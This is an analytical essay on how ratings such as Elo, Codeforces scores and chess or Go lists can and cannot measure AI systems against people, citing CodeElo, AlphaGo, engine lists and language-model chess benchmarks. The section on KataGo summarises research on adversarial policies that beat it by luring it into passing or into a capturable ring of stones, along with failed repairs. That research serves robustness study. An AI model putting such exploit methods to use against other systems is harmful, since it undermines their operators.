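People also have good and bad days, so an AI system's variation matters mainly if it is larger than theirs. The Elo formula assumes that the difference between two competitors' performances varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 315 points. If both competitors vary equally and independently, each one's performance has a standard deviation of 315/√2, or about 223 points.

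A person's performance rating varies somewhat more than this because the Elo formula allows for luck on both sides of a pairing, so it takes a larger rating difference to account for an unusually good or bad place. The standard deviation would rise to about 315 points if everyone else had the same rating, but would stay close to 223 in a field with widely spread ratings.

By this standard, most of the models in *CodeElo* were less steady than the Elo formula assumes people are. But 223 is an assumption of the formula, not a measurement of Codeforces users, which weakens the comparison. Researchers could check the figure by using the site's public contest histories to calculate performance ratings for people at the same level as each AI model, over the same contests.

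We can also use the assumption to estimate the error in people's live ratings. With w = 1/4, a standard deviation of 223 to 315 points per contest becomes a standard deviation of 84 to 119 points in the live rating. A simulated rating from 12 contests has an error of 87 to 144 points, so it is only slightly noisier than the live ratings. Chance error alone is no reason to dismiss such a rating, but it does make it meaningless to claim that a model is 50 points better than a particular person.

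Some rating systems account for differences in how steadily people perform. Topcoder's *Algorithm Competition Rating System*, from an older competitive-programming site, keeps a rating and a volatility for each coder, updates both after every contest, and limits how far one contest can move a rating. To keep the highest ratings stable, it reduces a contest's weight by 10% for members rated 2000 to 2500 and by 20% for those above 2500. Glicko-2, a rating system from chess, separates two kinds of uncertainty. According to a discussion on the chess site Lichess, each player has a rating deviation and a volatility, which measures how much the rating is expected to fluctuate.

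Topcoder uses volatility in predicting who will win. Its method treats performances as normally distributed, so the chance that A beats B depends on the rating gap divided by the combined volatility:

P(A beats B) = Φ((R_A − R_B) / √(V_A² + V_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and V_A and V_B are the volatilities of A and B. Codeforces does not store volatility, so its formula gives a steady competitor the same odds as an erratic one with the same rating.

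The odds implied by a rating gap can be quite wrong for an erratic AI system. If a model is rated 400 points above a person and both have a volatility of 223, the person would finish ahead in about 10% of contests. If the model's volatility were 400, that would rise to about 19%. Likewise, a model that erratic, rated 400 points below the world's best programmer, would beat that person in nearly one contest in five. An occasional win over a champion is therefore weaker evidence of equal skill when the system is erratic.

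## Does the rating depend on the field?

Choosing different contests can change an AI system's rating through luck, but it also changes the people the system is compared with. If the scale works, a competitor should get about the same rating from an easy field as from a hard one. For example, someone with a true rating of 1900 should finish behind about 91 of 1,000 people rated 1500, and behind about 909 of 1,000 people rated 2300. The Elo formula converts both places to a rating of 1900.

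The ratings that Quan and colleagues calculated for o1-mini in *CodeElo* fail this test:

| Contest class | o1-mini's rating |
|---|---|
| Divisions 1 and 2 combined | 1197 |
| Division 2 | 1541 |
| Division 3 | 1906 |
| Division 4 | 1792 |

On Codeforces, a player rated 1197 is a Newbie, the lowest title, and one rated 1906 is a Candidate Master, four titles higher. The overall rating of 1578 therefore depends on how many contests of each class Quan and colleagues included.

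Chance could easily explain the 114 points between Divisions 3 and 4, but not the 709 points between Division 3 and the combined rounds.

### What could cause the gap?

The Elo formula allows for weaker opponents, but the resulting rating is reliable only if the formula is accurate for very unequal pairings. In a Division 3 round, a competitor rated 1900 mostly meets people rated hundreds of points lower. Under the formula, someone rated 500 points lower has a 5.3% chance of finishing ahead. If the true chance were 3%, the calculated gap would be 604 points, and the stronger competitor would be overrated by about 100. Researchers could check the formula's predictions against the site's public standings.

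The top places in a large, weak field also correspond to very high ratings. If 10,000 people rated 1200 enter a contest, the equation in *CodeElo* gives 100th place a rating of 1998, 10th place 2400 and 1st place 2800.

This makes the assumption that a model submits its answers in the first minute important when it solves every problem. If 100 people also solve every problem, the model still comes first and gets a rating of 2800. Placing it 50th, in the middle of that group, would give it 2120. If this happened in one contest out of ten, the assumption would raise the model's average rating by 68 points.

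Speed probably helps more in the combined rounds than in Division 3 when a contestant doesn't solve every problem. In Division 3, speed only breaks ties, but in most combined rounds a fast solver can overtake people who solved more problems. Credit for speed therefore doesn't explain why o1-mini did so badly in the combined rounds.

Comparisons between papers may still be affected by how each one treats the top places. In Division 3, the rating of Wang and colleagues' larger model never exceeded 1733, while o1-mini *averaged* 1906 in *CodeElo*. The contests were different, but the two groups seem to have treated top places differently, even though both used rank inversion.

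At the other end of the standings, a floor can lower the average when a model solves nothing. Recording one contest as 0 instead of 1541 would lower an eight-contest average by 193 points, so two such results would more than account for the gap between Division 2 and the combined rounds. But o1-mini should rarely have solved nothing, because even at a true rating of 1197 it would fail both an 800-rated problem and a 1200-rated one only about 5% of the time. Weaker models would solve nothing more often, so a floor affects their averages much more.

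New accounts cause another problem, because Codeforces displays their ratings as near 0 but calculates their results as if they started at 1400. The user ellr, rated 1598, was surprised to gain points for finishing about 600th in a Division 3 round restricted to people rated below 1600. According to one reply, 5,000 rivals at 1400 would be enough to put ellr's expected place around 1,250th. According to another, accounts with low displayed ratings often finish near the top after only a few contests.

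A developer who uses the displayed ratings will underrate the model. In a field of 8,000 established competitors rated 1200 and 2,000 newcomers, 1,000th place gives a rating of 1638 if the newcomers count as 1400, but only 1538 if they count as their displayed rating of 0. Using 1400 will overrate the model if the newcomers are really beginners. If they perform at 1000, a model with a true rating of 1600 will be rated about 1685. Both errors are largest in the easier divisions, where most newcomers compete.

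Unrated rounds distort the field too. Chilli noted that Codeforces had declared one of AlphaCode 2's test contests unrated halfway through, and that many people had probably stopped competing. That would make any model inserted into the final standings rank too high. This affects only individual contests, so it can't produce a consistent difference between divisions.

The remaining possible explanation is the problems themselves. Their type is a more likely cause than their difficulty, since a one-dimensional rating can't account for type. The easier divisions tend to reward standard techniques and careful implementation, which suit language models. Combined rounds also have to challenge the best people on the site, and *Me and DeepSeek spent a weekend analyzing 8000 CF problems*, a hobby analysis posted on Codeforces in 2026, found that these rounds have the widest spread of difficulty.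 However, the rating scale is supposed to account for difficulty.

The evidence on problem type is mixed. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, which rates models from the problems alone, DeepSeek-R1 did 128 points better in Division 1 than in Division 2. This result involves a different model and pair of divisions, but it suggests that harder rounds don't always contain the kinds of problems that AI systems handle poorly.

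Strong competitors often enter Division 3 rounds unofficially, so researchers could use people with live ratings around 1900 as a control and calculate their ratings in each division the same way. If their calculated ratings also rose by hundreds of points in Division 3, the method would be at fault. If they stayed near 1900, the gap would come from the model's uneven abilities or from the assumptions about its submissions.

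### A scale that moves

Testing a model against the same division every year would remove some of these differences, but the skill that a given rating represents can also change, because Codeforces results determine only how far apart people's ratings are. If everyone on the site improved equally, nobody's rating would change, and a rating of 2700 would represent more skill than before.

People joining and leaving can also shift the scale. Someone who starts at 1400, falls to 1000 and quits leaves 400 points with the remaining competitors. Someone who starts at 1400, climbs to 2000 and quits takes 600 points away from them. If the others' skill hasn't changed, the first case causes inflation and the second causes deflation. Codeforces makes a small deduction after each contest to counter inflation.

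In April 2020, the user BOOBA added up the rating changes in five recent rounds and concluded that ratings were deflating:

| Round | Participants | Average rating change |
|---|---|---|
| 626 (Div. 1) | 788 | −7.2 |
| 631 (Div. 1) | 1,273 | −0.8 |
| 633 (Div. 1) | 1,392 | −10.6 |
| 635 (Div. 1) | 1,406 | −8.4 |
| 635 (Div. 2) | 14,830 | −10.5 |

These losses don't establish deflation, because newcomers were bringing in points at the same time. Newcomers then started at 1500, which was on average about 100 points above the typical active user, according to one reply. The two halves of Round 635 removed about 167,000 points, which would cancel the excess from about 1,670 newcomers. BOOBA's figures don't show how many people were new, so the net effect could have been inflation or deflation.

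Another reply said that ratings were actually inflating, since the top users were rated higher than the top users of a few years earlier. That isn't conclusive either, because the best people may have improved relative to everyone else, or the site may have attracted better people as it grew. Later that year, Codeforces lowered the starting rating to 1400, so each newcomer brought in fewer points. This would tend to lower the whole scale as older accounts dropped out.

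Settling the question would require a fixed reference point, such as an unchanged AI model run on contests from many years. Problem ratings wouldn't work, because Codeforces calculates them from the ratings of the people who attempted the problems that day. If the model's rating fell in later contests, that would suggest that human contestants had become stronger at a given rating. Researchers would first have to rule out memorised solutions and changes in problem style, which may also explain the falling ratings in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. Those ratings probably fell too fast for stronger contestants to be the only cause.

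Ratings can drift by different amounts in different parts of a pool. In *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to*, Ghita argues that regional chess ratings have separated so far that 2000 in Europe could be equivalent to 1700 in Asia. The article promotes Ghita's book on the subject, so its estimate of the gap warrants some caution. On Codeforces, such gaps are more likely between divisions than between regions. If regular Division 3 competitors were overrated relative to those in Division 1, a model would get a higher rating in Division 3 for the same ability.

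This makes it risky to compare ratings across years. Solvita's models date from 2026, but Li and colleagues rated them on contests from 2024. A rating of 3000 from those contests has to be compared with people's ratings in 2024, and it could be higher or lower on the 2026 scale. There is no good estimate of the difference, and the error bars in the previous section don't include it.

### AI use inside the human pool

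Since 2024, some of the supposedly human competitors in the pool have been using AI. Codeforces banned this in September 2024, shortly after OpenAI released o1. The Decoder linked the ban to that model's simulated rating of 1807. Under Codeforces' *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024), competitors may not enter all or part of a problem into an AI system to get code or a description of the solution, or ask it to fix a program that the judge has rejected. They may still use AI to translate problem statements directly, complete code syntax, and write simple boilerplate such as input and output functions.

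The rule first covered rated rounds, and MikeMirzayanov later extended it to unrated rounds whose announcements say it applies. Its main prohibitions were unchanged in the April 2026 version. They cover people who compete unofficially as well as registered contestants, so a developer can't simply enter a model in a rated round to check its simulated rating.

AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) went further, extending the site's restrictions to its hardest algorithm contests and banning all generative AI except for translation with a prescribed prompt. Its heuristic contests were more permissive. According to AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, published in August 2026, entrants could previously use AI for ideas and programming but not for automated, repeated improvement. Some of the people ALE-Agent beat in those contests may therefore have had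 legitimate AI help.

Codeforces relies heavily on matching code to detect cheating. If two entrants submit the same program and it wasn't public before the round, the site treats this as evidence of cheating. This can catch people who copy the same AI answer, but it can miss someone who gets a unique one. MikeMirzayanov acknowledged that the site can't strictly enforce every rule online, and compared the problem to detecting a person who secretly works with a large team. Um_nik, who coordinates Codeforces rounds, wrote in 2025 that the rules don't require AI-resistant problems, and that honest entrants would have to accept some cheating.

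### How much undeclared AI use is there?

The largest count comes from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR*, who analysed 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025, with about 4.8 million entries. They counted entrants whom Codeforces had removed from the standings after invalidating at least one submission:

| Division | Entrants removed |
|---|---|
| Divisions 3 and 4 | 2% to 3% |
| Division 2 | About 1.8% |
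| Division 1 | 0.18% |

These figures include ordinary copying as well as AI use, and they leave out anyone the site didn't catch. The removal rate didn't jump after the 2024 rule, and it fell slightly in Divisions 2 and 3. AI cheating could still have grown if it was harder to detect than copying.

Pan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this. After the rule, the share of accepted programs written in Python rose, and so did the number of people who solved problems at suspiciously regular intervals. To measure regularity, they divided the standard deviation of the gaps between a person's accepted submissions by the average gap, and they flagged anyone with a value below 0.2. They don't treat either sign as proof against any individual.

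The timing measure is especially weak for people who solve only three problems, the minimum for inclusion, because they have only two gaps between submissions. If the middle submission is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, the measure is below 0.2 in 14% to 20% of cases, depending on which version of the standard deviation is used. It is below the stricter threshold of 0.05 in 3.5% to 5% of cases. With millions of entries, the tens of thousands of extremely regular cases that Pan and colleagues found could largely be coincidences. The increase over time is more interesting, but a rise in the number of entrants could contribute to it.

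Interviews suggest that the removal figures are too low. One volunteer who monitors cheating told Pan and colleagues about people who had used AI in thirty contests without an automated check flagging them. An official at Luogu, a Chinese contest site, said that moderators could catch 200 AI cheaters in an evening, but the cheaters would return with new accounts. However, Pan and colleagues couldn't interview anyone who runs Codeforces, and these stories don't show how common AI cheating is.

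More recent evidence from Codeforces is patchy. After the site removed cheaters from its Good Bye 2025 round, ink65536 rose from 3,141st to 3,017th, and another user rose from 604th to 568th. If both changes came from the same clean-up, Codeforces removed 6% of the people ranked above the second user, but only 3.5% of those ranked between the two. ink65536 attributed all the removals to AI, but the changes in rank don't show why people were removed.

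The 6% figure is far above the 0.18% that Pan and colleagues found in Division 1. This may be partly because Division 1 requires a rating of 1900, while anyone can enter a combined round such as Good Bye, including someone with a new account and a strong AI model.

Complaints from 2026 range from Division 3 to Division 1. In February, *So many cheaters* (Ruzgar, 2026) described full pages of apparently AI-written programs in a Division 3 round. A month later, *I guess cheaters are now affecting the top 10 of div 1s* (123gjweq2, 2026) questioned a ninth-place finish by someone who had been placing around 1,000th in Division 3 a few months earlier, but acknowledged that this might be a strong competitor using a second account. An account named after ChatGPT came first in the unofficial standings of the same round.

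### What this does to the ratings

Cheating in any one contest usually has a small effect on an honest competitor's rating. For the Good Bye user, placing 604th instead of 568th would lower the performance rating by roughly 10 to 20 points and the live rating by 3 to 5. Codeforces can reverse such losses when it removes cheaters, so only undetected cheating leaves a lasting error. According to SirOcylder, Codeforces rolled back ratings after Global Round 29 in September 2025, where the standings had filled with unexpected solutions to one difficult problem.

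An account that always uses the same AI model does little damage to other participants' ratings once its own has caught up. If it is rated 2400 and performs at that level, the Elo formula predicts that most people will finish behind it. A new account does much more damage. Codeforces calculates its results as if it were rated 1400, which predicts that someone rated 1600 will finish behind it only 24% of the time. If the account performs at 2400, the true figure is 99%.

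As the account climbs, it takes points from the players it beats. If its owner abandons it at 2400 without being caught, about 1,000 points leave the pool. Two or three beginners who join at 1400 and quit at 1000 would put those points back. A steady supply of such accounts would lower honest players' ratings even if those players were as skilled as before.

The same accounts can lower an AI system's simulated rating. In the hypothetical contest with 1,000 human entrants, a model with 40 people ahead of it was rated 2412. Adding three undetected cheaters rated 1400, all ahead of the model, lowers its rating to about 2393. These three would make up 7% of the people ahead, close to the share that Codeforces removed near the top of Good Bye 2025. Adding 20 such cheaters instead would lower the model's rating to about 2300.

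Problem-based ratings also depend on the field, because extra AI-assisted solutions make a problem look easier. In the same field, a problem that 60 people solved would be rated about 100 points lower than one that 40 people solved. A model would then get less credit for solving it.

If most AI-assisted accounts had reached stable ratings, these errors would shrink, but the ratings would mean something different. A model rated 2700 would be level with a mix of unaided people and people using other models. Its percentile would also depend on how many AI-assisted accounts the site had.

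Developers thus face a trade-off when they choose test contests. Fewer entrants used AI in older rounds than in new ones, but the older solutions have been public for longer and may be in the model's training data. Using standings from after Codeforces removed the cheaters it caught helps. Using Division 1 rounds probably helps too, though the March example suggests that they aren't immune to cheating.

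Supervised contests offer a cleaner comparison. Pan and colleagues note that organisers of the ICPC and IOI search contestants and cut off internet access. Supervision can matter a great deal in mathematics contests. *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (Bradford, 2026) reports that results in supervised contests had barely changed, while a perfect score became the cutoff in a Canadian take-home test, which the organisers discontinued over cheating concerns.

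The ICPC and IOI don't produce Codeforces ratings, but they ask finalists to declare their ratings on online platforms. Researchers could compare these ratings with the finalists' results each year. If people with the same online rating began to do better on site, that would suggest honest competitors' ratings had deflated. If they did worse, rating inflation or undeclared AI use would be more likely.

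## What did chess and Go show about rating machines?

In chess, people and programs now have almost completely separate rating pools, unlike on Codeforces, where undeclared AI use has mixed them. By the mid-2000s, chess programs (engines) could beat even the best people, and serious matches between the two became rare. Engines are now rated on games against one another, and their highest ratings are more than 900 points above any a person has reached.

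### The Swedish list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) published engine ratings from 1984 to 2023. Its testers ran the programs against each other at tournament speed, with two hours for the first 40 moves. SSDF adjusted its early lists to match human ratings. The Chessprogramming wiki records six cuts between 1985 and 1989, which lowered the list by a total of about 180 points. In 2000, SSDF recalibrated the list using games against people and lowered the ratings by another 100 points because the top ones were too high.

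Tomic (2000) objected in a May forum post, *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, that subtracting the same number from every rating could not fix the list, because the best programs were rated too high relative to people and the weakest too low. Games between engines exaggerated the gaps because the programs all had the same main strengths, such as short-range tactics and tuned opening books. A program slightly better at these would beat its rivals regularly but gain less against a person who played differently.

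Tomic argued, without measuring it, that rating gaps between engines shrink against people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a 100-point gap between engines is worth only 80 points against people. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2607 at the end of 2000 to 3586 at the end of 2023. If 2607 was correct on the human scale, the later figure should have been about 3390. SSDF did not calibrate the list against people again, so nothing corrected any such error as new engines extended the list upwards.

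*The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* gives a 95% interval for each rating. These intervals account for chance in the results of the engines' games, but not for errors in the link to human ratings.

### Stockfish minus Carlsen

Magnus Carlsen's peak FIDE rating, 2882, is the highest any person has had. The table compares it with recent ratings of the engine Stockfish from Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a group of volunteer testers. The blitz rating comes from CCRL (2026). The other two, from *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), are for chess variants that shuffle the pieces' starting positions.

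| Engine and list | Rating | Lead over 2882 | Carlsen's expected score per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1, blitz, standard chess | 3792 | 910 | 0.53% |
| Stockfish 18, Chess324 | 3829 | 947 | 0.43% |
| Stockfish 18, Fischer random chess | 4093 | 1,211 | 0.09% |

In chess, the Elo formula predicts an average score, with a draw counting as half a point. If Carlsen never won, the blitz rating would imply that he drew about one game in 95, and the Fischer random rating about one in 530. Neither figure is reliable, because the two pools have no established common zero.

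Even if engine and human ratings shared a zero point, the playing conditions would differ. An engine's rating applies to a program running on a particular computer with a particular amount of time. CCRL's blitz games allow two minutes per side plus one second per move, adjusted to the speed of an older Intel processor, while Carlsen earned his rating in games lasting hours. Wizwand's *Chess Playing on Internal Chess Tournament Large-scale main results* lists Stockfish 16 at 2935 with 1.5 seconds per position and at 2711 with 0.05 seconds. On the Swedish list, the top rating jumped by 303 points in 2008, when a new version of the engine Rybka took the lead on a much faster computer, so the jump combines progress in software and hardware.

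Frequent draws also compress the ratings at the top, the opposite of the stretching that Tomic described. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports that a January 2026 version of Stockfish played 27,000 games against other engines, winning 8,937, drawing 16,705 and losing 1,358. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 points. It won 87% of the games that weren't drawn, which would correspond to 327 points. Games between engines can't show how often Carlsen could hold a draw.

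Testers' choice of openings affects how many games are drawn. CCRL's blitz games begin from a general opening book of up to 12 moves, and 45.9% of the nearly two million games were drawn. Sharper openings would produce more wins and larger rating gaps between the same programs. Against a person, an engine could choose openings that suit it, and the person could prepare for that engine.

Engines also mostly play opponents close to their own strength. In Banks's Fischer random list, Stockfish 18's opponents were rated on average only 45 points below it. Its 1,211-point lead over Carlsen is therefore extrapolated from a long chain of small rating gaps, and errors in those gaps can accumulate.

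Stockfish is far stronger than Carlsen and would win a match against him, but the difference between their ratings doesn't measure how much stronger it is.

### Handicaps and online bots

Games with a handicap can reconnect the pools, because they give the person a realistic chance. The *‘AI chess’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists a 2020 report that the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when the engine started without a knight. Under the Elo formula, that score puts the handicapped Komodo 280 points below Smerdon, with a standard error of about 190 points. Finding Komodo's full-strength rating would require knowing how many rating points a knight is worth, which depends on the players, since grandmasters exploit an extra knight more reliably than beginners do. A series of matches with smaller and smaller handicaps would give a better estimate.

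Engine accounts that play people online link machine and human ratings more directly, at least for weaker settings. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) uses such accounts to estimate the strength of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and a search that looks ahead. On the Go server KGS, three bots that used the network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th, among some of Europe's best players.

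This is only a rough comparison, because a player's KGS rank can differ widely from their European rank. Lukas Podpera was 53rd on KGS but 10th in Europe, while Dominik Boviz was 26th on KGS and 39th in Europe. Wang, Gleave and colleagues point out that people may concentrate less online or cheat by using AI, and that they can play a bot repeatedly and learn its habits. A full-strength engine would also win nearly every game, so its online results would show little more than that it was far stronger than its opponents.

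### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Google DeepMind faced the same problem with AlphaGo, its first Go program to beat professionals. In 2016, it calculated AlphaGo's rating from games against other versions of AlphaGo and other Go programs. It tied the scale to human ratings by fixing the European champion Fan Hui at 2908, which put the strongest version of AlphaGo at 3140. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan 5–0, but a perfect score isn't enough to calculate a finite rating gap between two players.

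A year later, DeepMind published ratings for several generations:

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5185 |

DeepMind included the results against Fan and Lee in this calculation because self-play alone had produced unrealistically high ratings, but there were few such games. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee corresponds to a rating lead of 241 points, with a standard error of about 190. AlphaGo Zero's rating is 1,446 points higher than AlphaGo Lee's, and that gap depends on games between programs. Because AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, the size of the gap had to be estimated from results against versions in between.

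Self-play can exaggerate rating gaps in the way Tomic described. A new version trains against copies of itself and may learn to exploit mistakes that only those copies make. If each of ten generations beats the one before it in 76% of games, the last is rated 2,000 points above the original. If only half of each gain carries over to other opponents, the improvement against them is 1,000 points.

DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess, shogi and Go. To rate it in chess, DeepMind had versions of AlphaZero play each other and Stockfish, rather than humans, at one second per move, and fixed Stockfish's rating at a published value. Any error in placing Stockfish on the human scale therefore also affected AlphaZero's rating. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. The Elo formula converts this result into a lead of only 52 points, although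 AlphaZero won about 26 times as many games as Stockfish.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

An unreliable link between pools makes a rating hard to interpret, even if the competitors are in the right order. Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed that the order can also depend on who plays whom. They trained programs, called adversaries, to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could play only legal moves, but during training and play they could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond to any position.

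Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired version. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% until shortly before the capture.

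This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversaries were poor at Go in general, and amateurs could beat them. The results therefore form a cycle:

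- Amateurs beat the adversary.
- The adversary beats KataGo.
- KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs.

The Elo model assumes that strength is transitive, with all players in a single order from weakest to strongest, so no set of ratings can represent a cycle in which an amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats the amateur. Under the Elo formula, the odds of these three wins must multiply to 1, because the three rating differences add up to zero. If each winner in the cycle won 97% of its games, the odds would be about 32 to 1 in every pairing, and their product would be about 34,000.

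If each pair plays the same number of games, every player wins half of their games. The best-fitting ratings are therefore equal, and they predict a 50% chance of winning in each pairing, although the true chance is 97% or 3%. More games would make these ratings more precise but would not improve the predictions.

Earlier research had suggested that games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger. The KataGo result is evidence against relying on this, although the adversary had the unusual advantage of training against a frozen opponent that couldn't learn from its losses. A professional who lost a ring of stones this way would probably be more careful in the next game. KataGo's rating can still predict its results against ordinary opponents.

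Opponents could also exploit the weakness without access to KataGo's network. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. On the Go server KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to win. The original adversary also won a few games against programs it had not trained on, including 8 of 132 against Leela Zero.

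### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that did even a modest amount of search, but training the adversary further restored much of its success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions and tried two other defences. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo.

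| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine alternating rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The adversaries trained for different lengths of time, so these win rates can't be used to tell which defence was best. Even so, they show that training on known attacks left openings for new ones. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version searched 512 positions per move.

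Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design originally developed for images. The new program reached professional level but was still vulnerable to ring attacks. They suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never explore the positions it evaluates wrongly.

KataGo's developers kept ring positions to a small share of its training data to avoid weakening its normal play. The repair would therefore hardly change KataGo's rating against ordinary opponents, so that rating couldn't show whether the repair had worked.

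### Chess ratings of language models

Language models are much weaker at chess than dedicated engines, so they can be compared with ordinary players. But their published ratings vary widely, even for the same model. OpenAI's o3 won an August 2025 tournament between models run by Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports an estimated human rating of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. Four months later, *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) rated o3 at 758 on its low reasoning setting.

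Kolasani and colleagues linked their scale to human ratings through the chess engine Dragon, which has adjustable skill levels. Its developers estimate that level 1 is rated about 250 on chess.com and that each further level adds 125 points. The researchers played o3 against levels 1 to 5 and level 10, then calculated its performance rating. That rating depends on the developers' estimates being right. According to a note on the project's leaderboard, LLM Chess, chess.com ratings can't be compared with FIDE ratings.

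Other lists have no fixed human reference. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Kaggle's current system, in which 39 language models play one another. In the chess ratings, the weakest model is set at 0, and each other model's rating is its lead over that model.

| Model | Rating | Source | What the scale is tied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1686 | Chessdom | Estimated human ratings |
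| o3, low setting | 758 | Kolasani and colleagues | Dragon levels on chess.com |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1315 | Plomecka and colleagues | Weakest of 39 models at 0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | Plomecka and colleagues | Weakest of 39 models at 0 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 1648, the highest in November 2026, measures its lead over the weakest model in the pool and is not a human rating. The slightly higher rating o3 had in August 2025 therefore doesn't show that o3 was better. Plomecka and colleagues describe their ratings as conditional on the models and games included. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 1869 on another leaderboard, 554 points above its Kaggle rating.

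Models trained specifically on chess have much higher ratings. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) rates one at 2630 and describes it as stronger than about 90% of grandmasters. That rating comes from games against Stockfish's skill levels. As *Mixture of Masters* (2026) explains, Stockfish's lower levels still look far ahead but are programmed to choose worse moves some of the time. The ratings of these levels come from games between versions of Stockfish, and vary with the hardware, software version and time allowed. The comparison with grandmasters therefore has the same weakness as the Swedish list after 2000, because the rating is anchored to another engine.

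The format of the test can matter as much as the anchor. Kolasani and colleagues normally make a model request the board and the list of legal moves before choosing one. When they supplied this information directly, o4-mini's score against an opponent that moved at random rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. Under the Elo formula, that is an increase of about 410 points, though the estimate is rough because each format had only 30 games. These ratings therefore partly measure how well a model follows the test's instructions.

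ChessBenchLLM uses a better human anchor. It has language models play Maia, a family of engines trained to imitate people at particular skill levels. These engines have played thousands of games on the chess site Lichess, and the benchmark fixes their ratings at the ones they earned there. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues also used Maia as an opponent and found that none of 13 language models could beat the version that imitates amateurs rated around 1100.

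Even this anchor reflects how engines perform against people, not how language models do. ChessBenchLLM's developer expects language models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. Rated games between the models and people on Lichess would test that prediction, especially if the same people could play the models repeatedly.

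## Can one number describe a system whose strengths differ from a person's?

KataGo's rating predicted its results against most opponents, but not against players who knew how to use a ring of stones to exploit its weakness. A contest rating can similarly fail to predict which problems an AI system will solve. Contest ratings work for people because those who solve hard problems can usually solve easier ones too. Under the Elo formula, someone rated 2700 has a 98% chance of solving a problem rated 2000, but an AI system may find different problems hard than people do.

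### o3's results, problem by problem

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* lists how many of o3's 1,162 programs were correct on each of its 102 test problems. On problem D of Codeforces Round 941 (Div. 1), rated 2900, 690 programs were correct. On problem B of Round 934 (Div. 1), rated 2000, only one was. Similar reversals occurred within single contests:

| Contest | Easier problem | Correct programs | Harder problem | Correct programs |
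|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Bye 2023 | E, rated 2300 | 6 | H1, rated 2700 | 1,059 |
| Round 934 (Div. 1) | A, rated 1300 | 116 | D1, rated 2400 | 848 |
| EPIC round, August 2024 | F1, rated 2600 | 12 | G, rated 3400 | 143 |

The formula gives every competitor, whatever their rating, ten times better odds of solving a 2300-rated problem than a 2700-rated one. In Good Bye 2023, o3's odds were about 2,000 times better on the 2700-rated problem than on the 2300-rated one.

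The figures below leave out the two final problems whose low listed ratings are probably errors. o3 wrote no correct program for either, and the problem just before each of them is rated 3500.

The system's performance was uneven even among problems with the same rating. Nine of the test problems are rated exactly 2300, and the share of correct programs ranged from 0.5% on one to 96% on another.

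This spread doesn't prove that o3 is more uneven than a person. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that seeing a question once may affect later answers to it, so nobody can make the same measurement on people. About half of the people rated 2300 solve a 2300-rated problem, but any one of them might solve it nearly every time or almost never.

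Averages over many problems avoid this difficulty, because the formula predicts what share of problems at each level a person should solve. The next table compares these predictions with o3's results, both for one program chosen at random and for the ten top-ranked programs that OpenAI submitted. The best-fitting rating is about 2150 for the single program and about 2890 for the ten.

| Problem ratings | Problems | One program: predicted solved | One program: actual average | Ten programs: predicted solved | Ten programs: actual |
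|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1400 | 28 | 27.9 | 25.1 | 28.0 | 28 |
| 1700–2000 | 13 | 10.9 | 7.9 | 13.0 | 12 |
| 2100–2400 | 17 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 16.5 | 17 |
| 2500–2900 | 18 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 12.9 | 13 |
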